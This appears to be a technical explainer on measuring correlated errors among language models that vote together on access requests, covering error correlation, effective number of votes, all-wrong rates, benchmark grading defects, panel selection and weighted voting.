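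CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree. When only the final answers are available, chance agreement on questions with m options is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both choose the same wrong option. When the models' probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead, so it also reflects how much probability each model assigns to its answer.

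Suppose two members each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 14. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they give the same wrong answer on 11 of those 14 questions, they agree on 85 in total, and CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.57. If their wrong answers never match, CAPA is 0.25. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it is 0.625 in both cases. For approve-or-reject votes, the two measures are equal if CAPA is calculated from the final votes alone.

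By this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which agrees with the effect of accuracy on both leaderboards. This could happen even if developers aren't building more similar models, because better models stop making mistakes on easy questions and their remaining mistakes fall on a small set of hard or misleading ones. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, two perfect models will seem to make the same mistake on each of those questions. CAPA doesn't remove either effect, because its chance term assumes that a model's errors fall evenly across questions and wrong options.

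Similarity also affects how models judge each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. In a federation where one member writes a candidate answer and the others approve it, the members most like the writer are therefore the least likely to catch its mistakes.

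### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In an October 2026 test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 four-option legal questions to 15 more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and counted an actual vote. The models had no web search. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be averaged over questions rather than pairs of models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

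A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, a difference of 19 questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote didn't help compared with the best model, but it scored higher than 11 of the 15 models and well above their average of 74.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Shared errors prevented most of that potential gain, and the vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, as much influence as the strongest.

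At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer from this that the group collectively "knows" the answer, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% score therefore doesn't show that any voting rule could have found the right answers.

The hardest questions also show how a test can create shared errors. Two of the ten hardest were about a government resolution that the models hadn't received, and another was about a court ruling too recent for their training data. In others the correct answer was "both" or "none", but models tend to choose a specific option instead. One question had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". In a working federation, the collector could prevent some of these failures by supplying the resolution or the ruling.

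Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups followed capability rather than developer, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But this comparison includes correct answers, so two strong models will look similar even if they make entirely different mistakes. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that models from one developer share more errors.

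### What causes shared errors

The best-supported cause of shared mistakes is the difficulty of the questions. Shared weights or training data can't explain why the students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes, and forty years later AI agents made errors in the geometry of the same program. Models that shared only the task would therefore probably still make some of the same errors.

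Questions with an attractive wrong answer probably lead different models to the same mistake. The 87% agreement on Colombian law fits this explanation, but it only shows that the models favoured certain options, not why. Comparing those options with the ones people choose would be a better test. If the models agreed on wrong answers that rarely tempt people, the cause would more likely lie in how developers build the models.

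In Kim and colleagues' regression, models with the same developer or architecture share more errors. This is an association, not an experimental result. Two models from one company may have the same training data, training methods and staff, and the regression can't separate the effects of these factors.

Overlapping web data is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, but these studies only infer it. If many websites repeat a false claim about a law, every developer that trains on those websites may teach it to its model. Ron and colleagues say shared training data could have affected their results, but they didn't test it. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on datasets with known, varying amounts of overlap and measure how often the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Goel and Manrique and their respective colleagues all compared finished models,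 often without knowing what data the models were trained on.

A model trained on another model's outputs could copy that model's mistakes directly. Such training could explain the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models, but so could a shared component or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

Similar training methods might also narrow the range of answers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that a single model's answers vary little between attempts, and that fine-tuning on human feedback reduces the variation further. That finding concerns repeated answers from one model, so it doesn't show whether the same training leads different developers' models to make the same mistakes.

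The designer has the most control over the wording of the question. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous specification of how to measure an angle. Clarifying the question seems a better remedy than sending each member a differently worded prompt, since prompting style mattered little in tests by Nogueira and colleagues. If several members have learned the same false claim about a law, a new prompt or another member with similar training is unlikely to correct it. Giving every member the text of the law might, if someone has checked that it is the right text.

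## Measuring how far the members' errors overlap

Published figures on shared errors come from exams, résumés and programming problems, and the overlap on a company's own access requests may be quite different. The designer therefore has to measure it by collecting requests with known answers, having every member vote on them, marking each vote right or wrong, and calculating a few statistics. The last step is to read the requests that every member got wrong.

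### From a calibration set to a table of errors

The requests with known answers form the *calibration set*. They should come from the stream of requests that the federation will judge, with vague descriptions and outdated attachments left in, because invented requests may be easier or may mislead the models in different ways. Dangerous requests are probably rare in the company's records, so a random sample may contain only a few. The designer can add more from past incidents and near misses, as long as the designer analyzes good and bad requests separately.

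No member of the federation should supply the known answers, because its mistakes would then be scored as correct, both for itself and for any member that shares them. Better sources are the actual consequences of each change, a test in a copy of the system, or engineers who label the requests separately and then resolve their disagreements.

Each member should vote alone, with the prompt, tools and settings it will use in service, and the collector should save the full replies. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models and counted unreadable replies as rejections. When they reviewed those 1,149 replies, 149 turned out to be approvals, one was a rejection, and the rest remained unclear. Counting unreadable replies as rejections marks them right on bad requests and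 wrong on good ones, so a member with broken output can look like a strict one.

The designer then builds a table with one row per request and one column per member, entering 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one. Suppose that two members each wrongly approve 50 of 250 bad requests, and that 26 of those requests are the same. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 250 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 10. The *error correlation* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns:

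(share both wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two members' error rates. The error correlation is (0.104 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.4. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two members are wrong on exactly the same requests.

Even with 250 bad requests, this estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.54. For the whole federation, the designer can find such intervals by repeatedly redrawing the requests at random, with replacement, and recalculating every estimate. Each draw should take a request's whole row, to preserve the overlap between the votes on that request.

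Pooling good and bad requests can make members' errors look correlated even when they are independent on each kind of request. Suppose two members approve every good request and 40% of the bad ones, with independent errors. If half the calibration set is bad, each member is wrong on 20% of all requests and both are wrong on 8%. The error correlation is then 0.25, although on the bad requests alone it is 0. The designer should use the correlation on bad requests to judge the risk of false acceptances, since these can only happen on bad requests, and the correlation on good requests to judge the risk of false rejections.

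### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* summarises how much the correlation reduces the value of a large panel. It is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the actual members.

Suppose all n members have the same error rate e, and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. Each entry in the table has variance σ² = e(1 − e), and two members' entries for the same request have covariance ρσ². The share of members that are wrong is the sum of the n entries divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of the share is

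[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For m independent voters with the same error rate, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven members with an error correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 7/(1 + 6 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent votes. As members are added, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.4 it can never exceed 2.5. If the correlation differs between pairs, the designer can use the average.

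| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Survey statisticians have long used this correction, known as Kish's design effect, for samples in which people from the same household or village give similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) apply it to teams of language models in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They also calculate a second effective number from the variety of the team's answers, and this number can be much larger. When up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model reconsidered their own answers to hard arithmetic problems, the effective number based on variety grew towards about six, while the one based on correctness soon stopped growing. A federation should calculate its effective number from errors, because thirty agents can give many different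 wrong answers without being any more likely to include the right one.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. Two federations of seven members illustrate this. In one, all the errors fall on the hardest fifth of requests, as in the earlier example, and each member is independently wrong on half of those. In the other, all seven members are wrong on the same 4.7% of requests, and each is independently wrong on 5.6% of the rest.

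| | Hard requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Each member wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both members of any pair wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Majority wrong | 10% | 4.7% |
| All seven wrong | 0.16% | 4.7% |

Although the two federations have the same effective number, voting halves the error rate in the second and leaves it unchanged in the first. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that accuracies predicted from correlation could be off by about seven percentage points for teams of different models. A designer can use the effective number to spot that a panel of seven may be worth only two votes, but should count the majority's actual errors in the table.

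### Latent correlation and the one-factor model

The error correlation depends on the members' accuracy as well as their similarity, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. Li and Hai therefore use the *latent correlation*, which comes from a model of how the votes arise. The same model is common in credit risk, where a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once.

In this *one-factor model*, each request has a hidden score for each member, which measures how misleading that member finds it:

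Zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

W is the same for all members and represents whatever makes the request misleading to everyone, while εᵢ is specific to member i. Both are standard normal and independent of each other, and ρ is now the correlation between two members' scores. A member with accuracy p is wrong when its score exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.8, this cutoff is 0.84.

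Nobody can observe the scores, so the latent correlation ρ has to be estimated from the votes. The *tetrachoric* method finds the value of ρ at which the latent-score model would produce the observed share of joint errors. For the two members that shared 26 mistakes, the latent correlation is about 0.64, compared with an error correlation of 0.4. A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.41 if both members are right 50% of the time, 0.37 at 80%, and 0.27 at 95%.

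The model also gives the error rate of an infinitely large majority. Once W has a particular value w, the members' remaining errors are independent, and each member is right with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × w) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, each member is right 91% of the time on a typical request (w = 0) but only 13% of the time on a very misleading one (w = 2). By Condorcet's theorem, an infinitely large majority is right whenever this probability is above one half and wrong whenever it is below. It falls to one half at w = Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, so the majority is wrong with probability

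Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is Φ(−0.842/0.775) = Φ(−1.087), or about 0.139. A single member is wrong with probability 0.20, so even an unlimited number of voters would remove less than a third of the errors. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of seven members is wrong with probability 0.154, so seven members achieve three quarters of the possible improvement. If their errors were independent, the probability would be 0.033.

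The two kinds of correlation are easy to confuse because papers often call both ρ. The formula for the infinite majority needs the latent correlation, 0.6. Using the error correlation, 0.37, would give an error rate of 0.083 instead of 0.139, making voting look far more effective than it is. The formula for the effective number needs the error correlation. With seven members, using the latent correlation would give 1.5 effective votes instead of 2.2.

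The limit also depends on the assumption that the hidden scores are normally distributed. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a shared cause leaves errors that adding voters can't remove if and only if it can push the members' accuracy below one half. Suppose that a fifth of requests have a confusing layout, which lowers every member's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.6. The members' errors have a correlation of about 0.19, but a majority vote among enough members would still be right on practically every request. The one-factor model doesn't allow this result, because a normal variable has no upper limit and some requests will always mislead most members. The designer can find out whether a real task includes such requests only by examining the cases themselves.

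### Correlations among 28 models

Li and Hai's votes cover four tasks:

- checking 400 claims against a piece of evidence;
- checking 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error;
- reviewing 357 short programs, 157 of which contained a planted bug that made them fail an official test;
- judging 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

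The study used 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from ten families, and eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model voted four times on every case, for a total of 174,384 votes. One vote was at temperature 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible, and three were at 0.7, which adds some randomness.

For open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. For repeated votes by the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and taking the majority of three votes barely improved the results. Asking one model three times is therefore a poor substitute for asking three models. But even with different models, if each member is right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 limits the federation to the equivalent of 2.7 independent votes,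 however many members it has.

Correlations vary widely around these averages. Between different families of open-weight models, the middle 90% of latent correlations ran from 0.24 to 0.85. Under the one-factor model with an accuracy of 0.8, a majority vote of infinitely many models would make 21% as many errors as a single model at the low end of that range and 90% as many at the high end. The choice of members could therefore matter more than their number. When Li and Hai enlarged randomly chosen panels from 3 to 25 models, the average loss, which combines false acceptances and false rejections, fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on the claims but rose slightly on the mathematics problems, from 0.895 to 0.921.

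A model's family was a poor predictor of these correlations. On bad cases, pairs from the same family had an average latent correlation of 0.48, lower than the 0.60 for pairs from different families. After Li and Hai adjusted for task and capability, the difference shrank to 0.06 and could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models, found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Li and Hai had only 20 open-weight models, many of them small and of very different sizes, so they could easily have missed a modest family effect.

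In the main test, the models had to answer with one word, and Li and Hai switched off the commercial models' reasoning. They later let 19 of the models reason first. Among the open-weight models, for pairs they could measure both ways, reasoning lowered the latent correlation on bad cases by 0.08 to 0.19, depending on the task. Only the drops on claims and misconceptions were clearly larger than chance. Among the commercial models, the correlation was high with or without reasoning. On misconceptions, it was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.76 with it. On claims, it was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.84 with it, but the first figure comes from three pairs of models and the second from only one.

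Overlap between accurate models' errors is hard to measure because these models make few mistakes. Li and Hai left out any model that approved less than 5% or more than 95% of the relevant cases, which excluded the best judges of bad cases along with models that approve or reject nearly everything. They also had to adjust about three quarters of the panels' correlation tables, because no set of hidden scores could have produced all the pairwise estimates in each table at once. However, a single shared factor fitted the correlations fairly well, with an average discrepancy of 0.11 against an average correlation of 0.55.

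A designer with a few hundred cases will face the same problem. If a member makes only three mistakes on 250 bad requests, its error correlation with any other member is almost meaningless, and the designer will learn more by reading those three requests.

### When every member is wrong

The *all-wrong rate*, β, is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Any rule that always returns one of the members' answers is wrong on those questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. This ceiling applies to voting, weighted voting and routing, but not to synthesis, which can produce an answer that no member gave.

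For approve-or-reject votes, the designer should calculate β separately for bad and good requests. No choice of q can prevent an error that all seven members make on the same request. If all seven approve the same 1% of bad requests, the federation will accept them even under a 7 of 7 rule, and if all seven reject the same 2% of good requests, it will refuse them even if one approval is enough.

Few federations will come close to the ceiling, because reaching it requires knowing which member to trust on each question. Adding a member also raises the ceiling if that member is ever right when all the others are wrong, even by a lucky guess. In the test on Colombian law, the ceiling was far above the majority's accuracy. A high ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a federation will do well, although a low one proves that it will do badly.

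The designer has to count β directly, because the correlations between pairs of members don't determine it. In the following example, three members, A, B and C, answer four questions in each of two federations:

| Question | Wrong in the first federation | Wrong in the second federation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both federations, each member is wrong on two questions, and each pair of members is wrong together on one. Independent errors would produce the same overlap, so all the error correlations and latent correlations are 0. Yet β is 0 in the first federation and 0.25 in the second, which gives the first the higher ceiling. Its majority vote is still less accurate, with three wrong answers compared with one in the second.

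### A shared blind spot that was a grading error

Defects in the answer key can inflate the count of questions that every model gets wrong, and so falsely suggest a blind spot common to the whole industry. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (Chen, 2026) corrects a study that tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The original version, from June 2026, reported that every model failed 17 of 330 questions, giving β = 0.052. Chen's September audit found that 16 of the 17 were grading defects, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that the grading program could not match to any response. The last involved a truncated answer. The corrected β is 0 out of 330.

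The original study's other signs of shared failure also mostly disappeared after the audit. Every question in the harder mathematics set and the programming contest set was solved by at least one model. Some of the programming problems have several correct outputs, so the grader needed special checkers to recognise them. For the science test GPQA, the original study had removed the multiple-choice options and reported that every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Most of those 10 made no sense without their options. Among 54 questions that did make sense, there were none that every model got wrong when a majority of five judging models decided whether an answer was correct, and four when all five had to accept it. In the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, only one of 124 questions was still answered wrongly by every model, and independent raters found it ambiguous.

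The mistake had looked convincing because the number of questions that every AI model got wrong exceeded the one-factor model's prediction, and the gap widened as the pool grew. Both a real shared blind spot and a faulty answer key would have this effect, because adding models corrects neither.

A few faulty reference answers can also distort the measured error correlation. Suppose two members each err independently on 5% of questions, and another 5% of questions have reference answers that no reply can match. The two members will appear to have an error correlation of about 0.49. For seven such members, the effective number of votes would appear to be 1.8, although their real errors overlap no more than chance predicts.

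Despite the corrected result, models may still share blind spots elsewhere. At least one model answered each of the 330 questions correctly, but β, the rate at which all the models are wrong, could still be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence. A federation of seven may have a higher all-wrong rate than the pool of 67, because it has far fewer chances of including a right answer. The best single model scored 98.8%, so by Chen's estimate any combination could gain at most 1.2 percentage points. The data can't rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points, though, because the sample is small and the best of 67 models probably scored that high partly by luck.

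### Reading the requests that everyone missed

Someone who knows the subject should therefore read every all-wrong request before the designer trusts the statistics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of physics tests that sorts apparent mistakes into three groups, which work equally well for access requests:

- Model error: the request is clear and the reference answer is correct, but the member's answer is wrong.
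- Grader error: the member's answer is correct, but the grading program doesn't recognise it, perhaps because it names individual rights where the reference answer has "write access".
- Benchmark error: the reference answer is wrong, or the request is ambiguous or lacks information needed to decide it.

Only the first group is evidence of a shared weakness in the models. An error in the benchmark may still reveal a problem that will also occur in real use. For example, if the calibration requests often omit the database an account needs, real requests probably do too, and the company should change its request form.

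Checking only the all-wrong requests would bias the results, because it would remove errors in the reference answers that count against the members and leave those that count in their favor. If an engineer and all seven models share a mistaken belief about a permission, the table will show seven correct votes. The reader should also check a random sample of the requests that every member apparently got right, without seeing the reference answers or the votes.

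Repairs to the grading program also need testing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of checks on AI benchmarks, describes seven faults in its own scoring software, one of which arose during the repair of another. Before recalculating the statistics, the designer should run the repaired program on a set of replies that people have already graded.

If genuine model errors remain, what went wrong matters more than how many there are. Suppose all seven members approved three bad requests because each relied on the same outdated network diagram. Replacing the diagram could fix all three errors. If the members had the right diagram but failed to trace an indirect route through it, the company could add a program that traces such routes and blocks the request regardless of the vote.

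## Choosing the members and their weights

The table of errors from the calibration set also helps the designer decide whether to vote at all. Voting should beat both the best member alone and several answers from that member at the same total cost. A federation that fails these tests may still protect against a malicious member, but the designer shouldn't expect it to make fewer honest mistakes.

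### The best member as a benchmark

In a panel of three, the majority overrules the best member only when the other two both vote against it. Voting therefore corrects the answer when only the best member is wrong, and makes it wrong when only the best member is right. The designer can count both kinds of request in the table.

Suppose the best of three members is right on 90% of requests, the other two are each right on 80%, and all errors are independent. A majority vote corrects the best member's errors on 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4% of requests and overrules its correct answers on 0.9 × 0.2² = 3.6%, so accuracy rises to 92.8%. If the other two are each right on only 70%, the vote corrects errors on 4.9% of requests and overrules correct answers on 8.1%, so accuracy falls to 86.8%. The vote is exactly as accurate as the best member when the other two are each right on 75%. If the two weaker members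 tend to err together, the vote is less accurate, because they outvote the best member more often when it is right.

A majority vote seldom beats the panel's best member unless the panel was chosen with care. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 possible panels of three from 30 models and scored them on 356 questions from the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The majority beat the best member in only 10% of panels, although in every panel another member correctly answered some questions that the best one missed. Part of the best member's lead was luck, because Kim picked it using the same questions that measured its accuracy. When Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of panels. The 4,060 panels also include mismatched trios that a designer would avoid.

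*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested letting one model's reasoning override the majority answer from repeated samples of another model on competition mathematics. This could improve a weaker model, but the tests didn't establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

These comparisons count all errors equally. A 5-of-7 rule may be less accurate overall than the best member and still accept fewer bad candidates. But a single model can also become stricter, for instance if its prompt tells it to reject when unsure. A fairer comparison adjusts the best member until it rejects as many good candidates as the panel does, then compares false acceptances.

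### Several answers from one model

Asking six models a question costs roughly as much as asking one similarly priced model six times. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), supports combining different models. In their method, several models answer and another model merges the answers. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

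Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the merging step but replaced the six different models with six answers from the strongest one. In their tests on AlpacaEval, this scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture. Alone, the strongest model scored 53.1% and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixture replaced good answers with much worse ones.

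They also tried 13 mixtures of three small models, each best at one of three subjects. The same small Qwen model merged six answers in every case.

| Accuracy | General knowledge | Code reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the subject's best model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the subject's best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

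On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the best model. Mixtures did better only when the questions covered all three subjects and the system had no information about which subject each question belonged to. In that case, two mixtures beat six answers from the best all-round model by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

This is good evidence against adding weak models, but weaker evidence about voting, because a model merged the answers instead of counting votes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Li and Hai found that one model's repeated approve-or-reject votes are nearly identical, so repetition helps much less with such votes. Even with more answer options, repetition can do harm. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a majority vote over repeated samples hurt on 57% of 198 hard science questions for one small model and 66% for another, presumably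 because the models favoured a wrong answer on those questions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for mixing models. Four models from different developers each answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and their most common answer was right on 70.0%. A vote over 32 samples from one of the four, Qwen3-235B, was right on 43.3%. To separate the effect of variety from that of strength, Liu also compared panels with the same size and the same average accuracy. Panels of distinct models scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher than repeated answers from one model, a difference of about four or five problems. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for answers from the same model, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families.

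Liu concedes that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. The models may also have been working under some handicap, since Liu's panel scored 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, while the 30 models in Kim's audit averaged about 75% on a sample of the same test. Voting might add less to models performing normally.

Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026), in *Mixture-of-Models*, report that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 73.3% to 90.0% when three open models scored one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. This result supports mixing models that discuss their answers, which is different from having them vote in secret.

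A mixed panel can also be useful when the designer doesn't know which model is best. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared debate teams of mixed small models with teams of identical ones, and most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best identical teams. In one comparison, the worst identical team scored 29.3%, the mixed team 61.9% and the best identical team 62.6%. Using the mixed team avoided the risk of choosing the worst model, and it scored only 0.7 percentage points below the best team. A designer with a good calibration set needs this protection less, although the best model may still depend on the kind of request.

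### Different prompts for the same model

Giving one model several prompts takes fewer resources than combining several models, and is done in the hope that the model's errors will be less correlated. Nitarach (2026) tested this in *Model Capability Dominates*, using AIMO 3, a contest in which a program has five hours on a single graphics processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. Over 21 runs that used the same prompt for every attempt, the average score was 39.3 out of 50.

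Nitarach then divided the eight attempts among four prompts, such as "start with small cases" and "work backwards". Three mixes scored 40, 40 and 38. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, but repeat runs scored 38 and 34. By contrast, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts under the original prompt. With 32 attempts it scored 26, because each attempt had less time.

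The data are too thin to support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety in the prompts made performance worse, since each mix ran only once and scores from identical runs ranged from 34 to 42. Changing the prompts made far less difference than the choice between the two models, whose scores were eight points apart. The contest used only one model at a time, so it doesn't test whether adding a second developer's model would help.

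### Choosing members by what they add

The most accurate candidates don't always make the best panel. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) choose members by how much each one's vote reduces the remaining uncertainty about the right answer, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. A member that is always right removes all of it, and one that guesses at random removes none.

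Suppose member A is right on 85% of requests. Candidate B is right on 84%, but it makes all of A's mistakes and one more in every hundred requests. Candidate C is right on only 75%, but its errors are independent of A's. Once A has voted, B's vote removes another 0.0024 bits of uncertainty about the correct answer, while C's removes 0.098, about forty times as much. A majority vote of A and two members like B would still be right on about 85% of requests, compared with 88% for A and two members like C whose errors are also independent of each other.

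The algorithm builds the panel one member at a time:

1. Collect every candidate's votes on yes-or-no questions with known answers.
2. Start with the candidate whose votes remove the most uncertainty on their own.
3. For each remaining candidate, calculate how much more uncertainty its votes would remove, given the votes of the members already chosen.
4. Add the candidate that removes the most, and repeat until the panel reaches the size that the budget allows.

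If the pattern of errors doesn't depend on which answer is correct, the quantity in step 3 is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Y is the right answer, Xⱼ is the candidate's vote and Eⱼ records whether that vote is wrong. X_S and E_S are the corresponding votes and error records for the members already chosen. A candidate scores higher for being informative and lower for repeating the existing votes. The last term offsets some of the penalty for repetition when errors follow a recognisable pattern, because a decision rule that uses the pattern can partly correct for them. For B, the three terms are 0.3657 − 0.9192 + 0.5559 = 0.0024.

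Turkmen and colleagues tested 13 models on 5,000 questions from MMLU, another general knowledge test, turning each question into one true statement and one false one. Their decision rule is more flexible than a majority vote. For each pattern of votes, it gives the answer that was more often correct when that pattern occurred in the calibration data.

| Panel | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Most accurate single model | 15.1% |
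| Six most accurate models | 14.9% |
| Six models chosen by added information | 14.1% |
| All 13 models | 17.1% |

In one run, the algorithm chose GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b and kimi-k2, then picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was right 79.8% of the time, over the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini, which was right 81.6% of the time. A version without the formula's last term chose GPT-4.1-nano third, despite its accuracy of only 69.2%, because it selected for difference at the expense of quality. On medical questions, five models chosen by added information had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the most accurate models.

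These gains are small. On MMLU, six models together have an error rate one percentage point lower than the best model alone, at several times the cost. The full panel probably did worst because 13 voters can produce 8,192 vote patterns, but the calibration data held only 8,000 cases.

Simple diversity scores are a poor substitute for this method. One measure in Kim's audit, the share of questions that two members don't both get right, ranked panels in almost the same order as their average error rate, so choosing the most "diverse" panel would mostly mean choosing the weakest models. Among panels of similar accuracy, those whose members more often failed together gained less from voting, but the rate of shared failure was still a poor predictor of which panels would beat their best member.

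With a few hundred cases, a designer can't reliably estimate how often many vote patterns occur, but can apply the voting rule to the table of errors and see how each panel would have done. Ten candidates make only 120 panels of seven, few enough to try them all. The designer can choose the panel that does best on half the cases and then test it on the other half, because the best of 120 panels will look better than it is on the cases used to choose it.

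### Weighting the votes

A federation can give more weight to the votes of its more reliable members. In the 1980s, Nitzan and Paroush, and later Shapley and Grofman, worked out the best weights for independent voters.

Suppose good and bad candidates are equally common, and member i judges either kind correctly with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Member i then approves a good candidate with probability pᵢ and a bad one with probability 1 − pᵢ. Once the votes are in, the designer can divide their probability given a good candidate by their probability given a bad one. An approval from member i multiplies this ratio by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a rejection divides it by the same number. If the ratio is above 1, the candidate is more likely to be good than bad.

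Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

and the candidate is more likely to be good if the approvals weigh more than the rejections. A member that guesses at random has a weight of zero.

Suppose three members are right with probability 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, their weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 1.39. If the first approves a candidate and the other two reject it, a plain majority rejects it. The weighted vote accepts it, because the first member's weight is more than the other two's combined weight of 2.77. The odds that the candidate is good are 19 to 16. Over many requests, the weighted vote is right 95.0% of the time and the plain majority 94.4%. With three members, a weighted vote either matches the plain majority or lets the best member decide alone. If the first member's accuracy were 0.9, its weight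 would be 2.20 and the other two could outvote it.

A member that recognises bad candidates better than good ones needs different weights for its approvals and rejections. If it approves 2% of bad candidates and rejects 10% of good ones, its approval has a weight of log(0.90/0.02) = 3.8 and its rejection has a weight of log(0.98/0.10) = 2.3.

The rule fails when members' errors are correlated, because its derivation multiplies their probabilities as if each vote were independent evidence. Suppose the first member is right with probability 0.9, and the other two are copies that always vote alike and are right with probability 0.8. When the copies disagree with the first member, the formula gives them combined odds of 4 × 4 = 16, against 9 for the first member, so the copies win. But the second copy adds no evidence, and the correct odds are 9 to 4 in the first member's favour. A federation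 that uses the formula is right 80% of the time, while the first member alone would be right 90% of the time.

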